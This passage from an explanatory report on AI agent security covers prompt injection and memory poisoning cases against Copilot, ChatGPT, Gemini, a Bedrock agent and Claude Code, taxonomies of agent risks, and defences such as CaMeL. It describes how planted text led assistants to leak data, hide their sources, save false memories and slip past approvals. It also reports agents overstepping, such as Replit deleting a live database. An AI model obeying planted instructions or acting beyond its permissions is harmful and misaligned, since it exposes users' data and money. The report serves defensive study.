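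3. The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address, so it passed the request on to the attacker.
4. Copilot can show which emails it used for an answer. The attack email included an instruction not to mention it, which Copilot followed.

The email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it to answer a question. The researchers couldn't know what the employee would ask, so they wrote a long email with sections on many common office topics and repeated their instructions in each. The attack in *Zombie Agents* used the same method to make a poisoned memory match unrelated requests. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

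Ravia calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. They did have to ask Copilot something, but most people with an office assistant will eventually do that.

The EchoLeak email stayed in the mailbox, where a later search could find it again, but the attack left nothing in Copilot's memory. It therefore resembles the poisoning of a document library.

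*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack didn't depend on an unneeded sending tool. The paper classifies Copilot's retrieval of the email as excessive agency because it brought an outsider's text into the same context as internal files. This is debatable, since an assistant that summarises mail has to read mail from outsiders. The ability to load images through a service that would contact any address is a clearer example of excessive agency.

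According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished in May, about four months after Aim Labs reported it. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of security flaws.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of a prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. However, their timeline records no exploitation outside the research, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence of a serious flaw in a widely used product, but not of actual harm.

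### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a single website could make ChatGPT leak a user's later conversations. He describes the attack in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. When the user asked ChatGPT to read the site, text planted there made it save an instruction in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT put the conversation into the address of an invisible image in its replies. When the app loaded the image, it sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to the attacker. ChatGPT loaded the memory in every new chat, so the user didn't have to visit the site again.

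Rehberger had reported the image leak to OpenAI in April 2023. OpenAI added a check for unsafe addresses that December, but only in the web version. The check ran in the user's app instead of on OpenAI's servers, so each new app needed its own, and the macOS app launched without one.

In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a website could also plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report because it considered the problem a model safety issue rather than a security issue. A month later, he combined the two problems in a working attack. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

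That fix stopped the leak through images, but a website or document could still make ChatGPT save a false memory, so anyone who found another way to get data out could rebuild the attack. Radware's later *ZombieAgent* demonstration, which is unrelated to the *Zombie Agents* paper, was similar. A file that the user shared with ChatGPT caused instructions to be saved in its memory, and ChatGPT then leaked sensitive data before answering each of the user's questions. Tests on ChatGPT's website by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that attackers could still plant memories in 2026.

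Google's Gemini generally doesn't use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it processes outside text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around this safeguard by delaying the attack. He uploaded a document and asked for a summary. The document contained an instruction to save certain facts if the user later gave a common reply, such as "yes". Gemini copied this condition into its summary and ended with a question that invited that reply. When Rehberger answered, Gemini treated the save as something he had requested. It recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat, and it gave the false age when he asked how old he was.

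Rehberger reported this to Google in December 2024. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and he had no fix to report when he published. The rating is fair for this demonstration, because the user has to upload a hostile document and keep talking, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves something. Rehberger compares the attack to phishing but argues that the effect on an individual could be significant.

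Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini-powered assistants through everyday channels such as emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The scenarios included permanent memory poisoning and tool misuse. They show that the weakness extends beyond one unusual document, but the number of scenarios doesn't indicate how often each would succeed.

### A test agent on Amazon Bedrock

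In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which describes an attack on an agent the team had built itself. The agent was a simple travel assistant, made with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, that could book trips and read web pages.

With memory switched on, Bedrock has a model summarise each session when it ends and adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. The researchers attacked the summarising step by hiding text in a web page about national parks and using forged markers to make part of it look like instructions for the model that writes the summary. The victim had to give the assistant the link, so a real attacker would have to persuade them to do so.

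In the first session, the assistant answered the question about parks normally, because the hidden text had nothing to do with the user's request. The attack appeared only in the summary, where the model listed the attacker's instructions among the session's goals. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking. It also put the booking details into a web address and opened it with its page-reading tool, which sent the details to the attacker.

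The assistant could leak data through the same tool it used to read websites. Limiting which sites it could open would have blocked this route.

Unit 42 doesn't consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock, because any agent that reads outside text has the same underlying problem. The team ran the attack with Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, switched off. Amazon told the researchers that the filter's setting for prompt attacks protects against this risk. Unit 42 agrees that the filter and another built-in check can stop the attack it demonstrated, but didn't test whether a revised attack could get past them. The attack worked on a lightly protected agent, and nobody has published how many Bedrock agents have so little protection.

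### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco's researchers found a way to rewrite the memory files where Claude Code keeps notes about each of a user's projects, and named the attack MemoryTrap. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, where the model gave them the same authority as the developer's instructions. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the researchers writes that a routine developer workflow could turn into persistent prompt injection.

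The attack begins when a user asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude Code offers to install the packages that the project needs, and the user approves. One package contains a script that runs during installation, which is a normal feature of the package system and a well-known way to spread malicious software. The script makes three changes:

- It overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer.
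- It changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the context window before each of the user's requests.
- It edits the user's terminal settings so that the memory feature turns back on whenever Claude Code starts, even if the user had disabled it.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to store an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. Claude Code gave no warning and recommended writing the key into the project's shared source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it.

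As with *MemoryGraft*, an attacker who can run code could also do damage directly, in this case by stealing the API key. Poisoning the memory adds slower damage, because the bad advice goes into software that other people will use and continues after someone removes the package.

After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt. Cisco writes that this "significantly reduces" the danger but doesn't mention any change to the global setting or the terminal settings. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) goes further, describing MemoryTrap as remediated and a single poisoned memory as spreading between users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts). Cisco's account demonstrates the effect on one user's projects and mentions spread to teammates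 only as a possibility.

Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any script the user runs. It also holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a common position in computer security, and Anthropic can't easily protect Claude Code's files from a program that has the user's permissions. But the user in this case approved the installation of a package, not a change to the memory of every project. A coding agent that offers to install packages also makes it easier to approve one without checking it.

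### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of attempts to poison memory outside research comes from Microsoft (2026), which reported in February that ordinary companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in AI assistants. Many websites now have a button for summarising the page with AI, which opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request was for a summary but also included an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source on financial topics.

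Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some companies went beyond asking for trust and tried to store a full advertisement, including product features, in the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the trend partly to free tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

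These 50 requests are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked on the links, how many assistants saved the memory or whether any assistant changed its recommendations. It did publish a search query that customers can use to find clicks on suspicious links, so some of this information should be available. The report includes a staged example in which an assistant saved a fictional website as a trusted source. Its stories about a company that signs a bad contract and a small business that loses its savings are also invented.

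Microsoft acknowledges that the requests worked better on some assistants than on others and that their effectiveness changed over time. In several cases, researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot.

The number 50 counts different wordings, so it also doesn't measure how common the practice is. A single wording could be behind a button on thousands of pages, or on one page that nobody visits. The search covered links sent by email, although the buttons are on websites. Microsoft's published queries look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so if its own search worked the same way, it would have missed requests that were worded differently.

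This kind of injection is particularly hard for an assistant to recognise because the company writes the text, but the user's click submits it as the user's own message. Most defences against indirect injection rely on trusting outside text less than the user's words. The definition by Zhang and colleagues still covers this case, because the company has no authority to decide which sources the user trusts. However, the assistant can't apply that definition without knowing who wrote the request.

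A biased recommendation is probably a minor problem next to stolen data for most products. But Microsoft points out that many of the websites also publish comments from strangers, and an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust its comments too. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no example of it happening.

### Planted instructions on the public web

An agent that browses the web itself can encounter planted text without a user clicking a button. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners, content contributors and outside attackers can all put instructions in a page.

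Google looked for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion English-language web pages each month. Its researchers searched for known injection patterns and then, according to SecurityWeek, used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. The remaining instructions included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

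Most of the prompt injections Google found on websites seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking, according to findings quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Several websites contained commands meant to delete all the files on the computer of anyone using an AI assistant. Google gave one simple injection as an example and considered it unlikely to succeed. It found few signs of the advanced techniques that researchers have published.

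The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This could mean many new attacks or only a few, depending on how many there were in November. Two points in time are also too few to establish a trend.

Forcepoint, a security company, ran a separate search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several domains, which its researchers took as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. However, people may have copied injections they saw on other pages. Many websites can also end up with similar text without working together if they use the same tool, as with the free tools for adding AI summary buttons.

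These scans are good evidence that people are planting instructions on the web and that most of those instructions are crude, but weaker evidence that skilled attacks are rare. A search for known patterns tends to miss text written to avoid them, which is how EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier. Common Crawl also consists mostly of static websites and doesn't cover private mailboxes, shared documents or workplace chats. An attacker with a specific target would be more likely to use those channels than a public page that anyone can inspect.

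A scan also can't show whether an agent read a page or followed the instructions on it, so these findings are evidence of attempted attacks, not of harm.

### Do attackers use memory poisoning yet?

*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), published in November, says attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and describes it as a technique demonstrated mainly by researchers. At first sight, this contradicts Microsoft's suggestion nine months earlier that promotional memory poisoning was already widespread.

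Much of the conflict depends on who counts as an attacker. O'Flaherty's article is about a security threat to firms, and Microsoft's findings agree with it there, because Microsoft found businesses promoting themselves and no criminals. But if an attacker is anyone who tries to change an assistant's memory without the user's knowledge, then Microsoft found 31 in two months, and the statement that only researchers do this is wrong.

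Microsoft and O'Flaherty's article disagree about scale. Microsoft's word "widespread" is too strong for 50 wordings from 31 companies, especially without a count of clicks. But the claim in O'Flaherty's article rests mainly on the view of one practitioner, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, rather than on a count. Someone in his job would probably hear about a large wave of attacks but might miss a few quiet ones.

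*Trust your AI agents?*, O'Flaherty's IT Pro article, describes the main example from the Forcepoint research that prompted it. A travel assistant read hidden text on a web page, saved a fake booking provider as a useful fact and later recommended it. This was a proof of concept, so it shows a flaw but not whether attackers have tried to exploit it in deployed agents.

The lack of known victims is also hard to interpret. A user whose assistant recommends the wrong supplier may never suspect that its memory was manipulated, but we can't assume that unnoticed attacks have happened. The companies that run the assistants could best find out by checking how many stored memories match the wordings that Microsoft found.

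## How do threat models classify the three risks?

A firm can use a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, to decide what to check before it deploys an agent. Too few victims have been documented for it to rely on past losses. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes threat modelling as looking at a system as an attacker would and asking what it does, how it could fail, what to do about that, and whether the response was good enough.

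Threat models classify the risks mostly by expert judgement. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and suppliers for its Top 10 list of agent risks. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 after interviewing outside developers and reviewing current and planned designs. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) described that first version as "largely forward-looking".

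Experts can show that a failure is possible and explain how it would happen, but they can't show how often it happens. Agreement between their lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts work together. Two leaders of Microsoft's red team and a NIST researcher sat on the review board for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). OWASP also drew on NIST's work for its earlier catalogue of agent threats.

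### Five schemes compared

The table shows where the three risks fall in each scheme. OWASP uses T1 to T17 for the threats in its catalogue and ASI01 to ASI10 for the entries in its agent Top 10. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

| Scheme | Goal hijacking | Memory poisoning | Excessive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent threats | T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | T1, Memory Poisoning | No entry, but partly T2 (Tool Misuse) and T3 (Privilege Compromise) |
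| OWASP's agent Top 10 | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | No entry, but partly ASI02 and ASI03 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Under prompt injection, the method | AML.T0080, Memory Poisoning | Not an attack technique |
| NIST | Agent hijacking | Not part of its work on hijacking | Not part of its work on hijacking |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | No entry | Memory poisoning | Excessive agency |

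The ATLAS number is the one Microsoft cites in its report on companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memories. ATLAS and NIST's work on hijacking both cover attacks, so neither has an obvious place for a design fault that exists without an attacker.

The schemes are most consistent on memory poisoning, though they differ on what counts as memory. OWASP includes short-term memory, which covers the context window of the current session. If a planted sentence in an email misleads the office assistant ten minutes later in the same session, OWASP could call that memory poisoning. In June 2026, Microsoft created a separate category for such cases, called session context contamination.

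The classification of goal hijacking is less settled. OWASP places "agent hijacking", a term it takes from NIST, under T2, which covers tool misuse, but also calls it a common route to T6, which covers changes to the agent's objective. The same attack therefore belongs to both categories.

Microsoft's first taxonomy, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), had no entry for goal hijacking because it treated a changed goal mainly as an effect. It listed two such effects. In "agent misalignment", the agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator didn't want, whether or not anyone attacked it. In "agent action abuse", the agent keeps its original purpose but also serves the attacker's, as when the office assistant writes the summary but also emails out the contracts.

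Microsoft added goal hijacking as a separate failure in June 2026, explaining that the first version hadn't clearly distinguished how an attacker compromises an agent from the attacker's aim of redirecting it. The new entry covers instructions that look like part of the legitimate task but change the final goal, without fully compromising the agent. It is narrower than ASI01 because it excludes crude orders to abandon the task, which would not look legitimate.

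### Where excessive agency went

OWASP's LLM list has an entry for excessive agency, but its agent Top 10 divides the idea up instead of giving it its own entry. Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain that OWASP had already covered excessive agency and wanted to go deeper into agent security.

ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak inherited access. Excessive autonomy has no entry of its own. OWASP addresses it through the design principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs.

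Two examples from Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026) show the difference between ASI02 and ASI03. In the ASI02 example, a tool accepts requests such as clearing out old items. An attacker makes current records look old, and the agent deletes them with permissions it was meant to have. In the ASI03 example, a programming assistant holds a powerful GitHub login, which leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker then gets that agent to make a private project public.

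Dividing the idea this way is practical because one person may choose an agent's tools while another manages its logins. But ASI02 and ASI03 both describe misuse. If the office assistant has an unneeded payment function that it never uses, neither entry describes the problem, although excess privilege appears as a possible cause of misuse. A firm that worked only from the ten titles could overlook the function until somebody exploited it.

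Harm without an attacker is even harder to classify. Sotiropoulos classifies Replit's deletion of a live database as ASI10, Rogue Agents. OWASP's catalogue of agent threats lists the same incident as a supply chain attack, a category for tampered components. Yet the catalogue attributes the loss to poor separation between test and live systems and to tools without a sandbox. Neither label directly identifies the unneeded permission to delete live data.

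Microsoft keeps the name "excessive agency" but defines it partly by what the agent does. Its entry describes an agent that is given too little scoping and direction and then acts beyond what people expect. In the example, a manager asks for advice about an employee who is performing badly, and an agent with full access to the personnel system dismisses the employee. OWASP would classify that access as excessive even if the manager had never asked for advice.

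A separate Microsoft entry, "incorrect permissions", covers agents that can do more than their users can, whereas OWASP compares an agent's permissions with its task. The accountant is allowed to pay invoices, so the office assistant's payment function would meet Microsoft's standard, but it would fail OWASP's if the assistant's job was only to make lists.

### One poisoned invoice under every scheme

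Suppose the false account number in the office assistant's supplier note came from a fake invoice, and the assistant later pays the attacker without needing anyone's approval.

| Scheme | Best fit | What could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent threats | T1 and T2 | T15, Human Manipulation, if the accountant approves the payment because she trusts the assistant |
| OWASP's agent Top 10 | ASI06 and ASI02 | ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, if she approves it; ASI01 if a new recipient counts as a new goal |
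| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0080 | Little, because the technique is the same whoever approves the payment |
| NIST | Agent hijacking | Whether a false fact, rather than an instruction, can hijack an agent |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Memory poisoning | Excessive agency as well, if the firm expected the assistant to ask before paying a new account |

OWASP's examples confirm that the classification depends heavily on whether a person takes the final step. Its catalogue uses T15 for an invoice fraud in which planted text makes an assistant replace a supplier's bank details and the user then makes the transfer. Sotiropoulos similarly uses ASI09 for an assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because of a poisoned memory, after which a finance worker approves it. In both cases, the planted content could be identical to that in the invoice example above, where the assistant pays without approval.

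Experts using the same list choose different entries for similar attacks. Sotiropoulos uses ASI01 for an email that makes an assistant send old messages and attachments to an outsider. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* uses ASI02 for an invoice-processing agent tricked into emailing out sensitive documents. Both choices are reasonable, because in both cases the attacker changes the agent's goal and the agent misuses a tool to achieve it.

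The overlap arises because OWASP organises its catalogue around six questions, including whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on memory, uses tools or needs a human to do its job. An attack that passes through several of these parts gets several labels. This helps a firm design an agent, since each label prompts a check on a different part, but it makes incidents harder to count because the totals depend on which label each incident gets.

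### Microsoft's memory test

For an experiment in Microsoft's taxonomy, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could answer a message, ignore it or notify the user. The assistant had separate memories for facts, past events and procedures, and decided what to save in them and when to search them. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) credits Giorgio Severi with leading the work.

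The attacker sent one email, before all the others, with an instruction to forward later messages about the company's internal code to an outside address. The researchers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten for each of the assistant's three possible responses. The attacker wanted the ten that needed an answer, because they were all about internal code.

The attack succeeded on four of those ten. In the other six, the assistant answered without searching its memory. The researchers then changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to search its memory before answering any email and to save new information relevant to the user's work. With this prompt, the assistant searched every time and forwarded the email in more than 80% of cases.

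So the assistant had stored the poisoned memory from the start, and the failures came at retrieval. A developer could easily add the same sentence to the prompt to make the assistant more helpful, without realising that it also made an existing poisoned memory more dangerous. The assistant still handled unrelated mail correctly, so ordinary use would not have revealed the problem.

The wording of the attack affected how easy it was to notice. With a simple instruction, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply. After the researchers reworded the instruction, the assistant replied normally to the sender and then forwarded the conversation separately.

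The size of the effect is uncertain. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74% (95% interval), and Bryan and colleagues don't give the number of trials behind the 80% figure. They also tested only one model, now old, and one topic that matched the planted instruction. The evidence for the cause is more convincing than the success rates, because the attacks that failed all failed for the same reason, and the change to the prompt removed it.

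### A year of attacking deployed agents

Microsoft based its June 2026 revision on 12 months of red-team tests on deployed agents. The testers found indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning "at high frequency", often together. They gained access most reliably through outside content.

The testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore people down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful operation into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In several tests, they caused serious effects such as data theft with no human action after the user started the agent. OWASP would treat a missing approval as excessive autonomy, but these systems were supposed to have approvals, and the testers got around them.

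This is better evidence than a forecast because it comes from systems in use. But Microsoft reports the frequencies only as "high" or "very high", for example, and does not give the number of tests or systems. Red teams also look for weaknesses, so their success shows what a skilled attacker could do but does not measure how often criminals do it.

### OWASP's ranking and the incident records

Records of real incidents could supply the missing data on frequency. OWASP (2026) used such records for the first time in the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, published in August. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort into categories.

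The ranking still depends mainly on opinion. A vote by practitioners counts for 75% and the incidents for 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. If OWASP scored each risk from 0 to 100 on both measures, for example, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents would score 75. A risk with the highest possible incident score would need about 67 on the vote to match it. Under such a scheme, incidents can change the order of risks with similar votes but will rarely outweigh a large lead in the vote.

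SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranked first again, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, which includes attacks that run up computing costs, rose further, from tenth to sixth. Memory poisoning has no entry of its own, but Invicti notes that OWASP has widened its prompt injection category to include attacks that persist in memory.

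In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti instead describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the two fully agree. Zenity sells security for agents and supports the OWASP project, so it has an interest in the result. Even on Bargury's account, the vote and the incidents moved in the same direction. The incidents therefore support the new rank but probably didn't cause it, because practitioners would have put excessive agency near the top anyway.

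### Why did so few records show prompt injection?

Prompt injection ranked much higher in the vote than in the incident data. CyberSaint reports that it would have fallen out of the top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident ranking to a "defense effect", meaning that years of work on defences have kept successful attacks rare even though applications remain exposed.

There is some support for this, since current models resist the old AgentDojo attacks much better than earlier ones did. But Microsoft's testers found that outside content was their most reliable route into deployed agents, which suggests that defences are not generally good. The defence effect also implies that successful attacks would be more common without the defences, but OWASP has no earlier count to compare with. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first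 time it had enough data to influence the ranking.

A low count could also mean that few skilled attackers have tried. Google's scan of public web pages found mostly pranks and crude attempts, which fits this explanation as well as it fits good defences. The difference matters to a firm because only good defences would keep protecting it if attackers became more interested.

Under-reporting is another plausible cause. A hijacked assistant can still finish the user's task, so the victim may not notice anything to report. A company may also decide that a reported flaw isn't a vulnerability, as OpenAI did when it closed Rehberger's report about false memories in ChatGPT. Vulnerability databases work best for specific faults that a supplier can fix in a specific product, but susceptibility to planted text is a general property of current models. Other risks are under-reported too, so under-reporting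 can lower prompt injection's rank only if people miss or reject injections more often than other incidents. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

The databases may also record what happened without recording why. If a firm reports that its assistant emailed contracts to a stranger, the report describes a disclosure of sensitive information. It may not mention the injection that caused the disclosure if nobody kept the email containing it. If an assistant makes a wrong payment, a classifier can label it excessive agency without knowing whether an attacker was involved, because OWASP's definition applies regardless of why the model went wrong.

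This explanation accounts for more of the pattern than good defences do. Classifying injections by their effects would lower the count for prompt injection and raise the counts for information disclosure and excessive agency. Effective defences against injection should reduce all three, although disclosure and excessive agency have other causes that could keep their counts high. The 1,075 records that lacked enough detail to classify could also lower the count for prompt injection, since an injection is hard to identify without the text that the model read.

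OWASP could test this by coding the cause and the outcome separately in a random sample of the records, allowing "unknown" as a cause. If most disclosures and harmful actions had unknown causes, the low count for prompt injection would be weak evidence of how often it happens. To test the defence effect, OWASP would need figures from companies that run agents on how many injections reached them and how many they stopped.

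The count for excessive agency should be treated with the same caution. Incident reports often describe a harmful payment but not the job the firm had given the assistant, so a classifier may also count harm done with permissions the assistant needed. The records are good evidence that agents' actions cause harm, but weaker evidence that unneeded permissions were responsible.

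## Which defences work against which risk?

A firm can defend its office assistant at four points: in the model, in the software that runs the model, in the memory, and in the permissions the firm grants. A defence at one point may do nothing about a risk that arises at another. For example, training a model to ignore planted instructions does not limit any permission it has to make payments.

### Training and detectors

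Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. They can also add a detector, a separate classifier that looks for injected text and blocks it. Papers that propose such defences often report attack success rates near zero, but many test against fixed lists of old attacks. An adaptive attack, designed to beat the particular defence, is a much harder test.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The table covers ten of them, leaving out the two that mainly target jailbreaks.

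| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | All cases tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injected text | Over 90% for each |
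| PIGuard | Detects injected text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags tool calls that occur both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a test model from a secret task | All cases tested |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and Meta SecAlign's reported rate was 2%. The adaptive rates come from several benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they do show that a low rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. Zhan, Fang and colleagues similarly beat all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, succeeding more than half the time against each.

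Human attackers did even better than automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on a selected set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while in each scenario at least one participant succeeded.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. They could use a lot of computing power, and the automated search against detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who emails the office assistant normally gets no such score. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, the kind Google mostly found on public web pages.

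Russinovich's 2026 defence, CounterSteer, subtracts a fixed pattern from the model's internal activity wherever the model reads a tool result, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. He tested it against an adaptive attacker that succeeded 67% and 73% of the time on two undefended open models. With the defence, the rates fell to 17.5% and 18.8%. Across five models, CounterSteer kept between 93% and 100% of performance on ordinary tasks.

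Those rates are still high for an assistant that can pay invoices. CounterSteer also blocked all 2,052 attacks replayed from an earlier human competition, but this was again a fixed list, written for other systems. No crowd of skilled people has yet attacked CounterSteer itself the way Nasr and colleagues' participants attacked the older defences. Installing CounterSteer also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

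False values also remain a problem. In a search for wordings that would beat CounterSteer, 3 of 18 attempts to make the agent call the attacker's tool succeeded, as did 5 of 18 attempts to put a false value into a legitimate call. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, but it fits Russinovich's finding that the two attacks affect the model at different points. He recommends controls that track where each value came from.

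### A plan that outside text cannot change

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the part of the system that decides what to do, so it does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split the work between two models, only one of which has authority (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

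Suppose the accountant asks the office assistant to pay the invoice that arrived from a certain supplier this morning. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model receives the accountant's request but none of the firm's mail. It writes a short program: find the message, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the register, and make the payment.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
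3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type, here a number.
4. The interpreter stores the number with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. Any value computed from it gets the same tag.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call, its values and their tags, and either allows or refuses it.

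If the email tells the assistant to send out the firm's contracts, only the second model reads that instruction, and it cannot send anything. The program has no step that sends contracts, and nothing in the email can add one. The attack therefore fails however it is worded. Training has not so far provided this guarantee.

The tags deal with a different danger, that the program takes the right steps with the wrong values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an agent takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its untrusted tag. The policy requires a trusted subject and body, so the attacker can't alter either. But it doesn't restrict the recipient, so the attacker could still have the genuine message sent to the wrong person. Requiring a trusted recipient as well would prevent that, but would also block every honest request to reply to an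 address found in an email.

### False data inside a permitted plan

The invoice program has the same weakness. The account number comes from the firm's register, but the amount comes from the email, so an attacker can increase the payment by writing a larger figure. If the policy blocks every amount from outside, the assistant can't pay invoices unaided, but accepting every amount allows the fraud. A better policy is to check the amount against the purchase order, if the firm has one.

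An attacker can also exploit a choice that the plan already contains. If the program pays overdue invoices and lists the rest, a false "overdue" notice triggers a payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It is especially hard to stop in agents that operate a computer through the screen, because a policy is easy to apply to "pay this account" but not to "click here".

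*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems where one agent calls another. The design keeps untrusted data out of the instructions that the second agent's planner receives, so a sentence planted in an email can't become an instruction to that planner. It doesn't prevent branch steering, in which the attacker only selects from calls that the original plan allowed.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, adds that data can leak through side channels or through a series of transfers that the policies allow individually.

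Nikolaou and colleagues try to catch some of these problems by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules for payments is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step of every possible run", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any payment that uses an untrusted recipient or amount, whichever branch the program takes. Other rules can require approval before a certain action. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express this because they examine one call at a time. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

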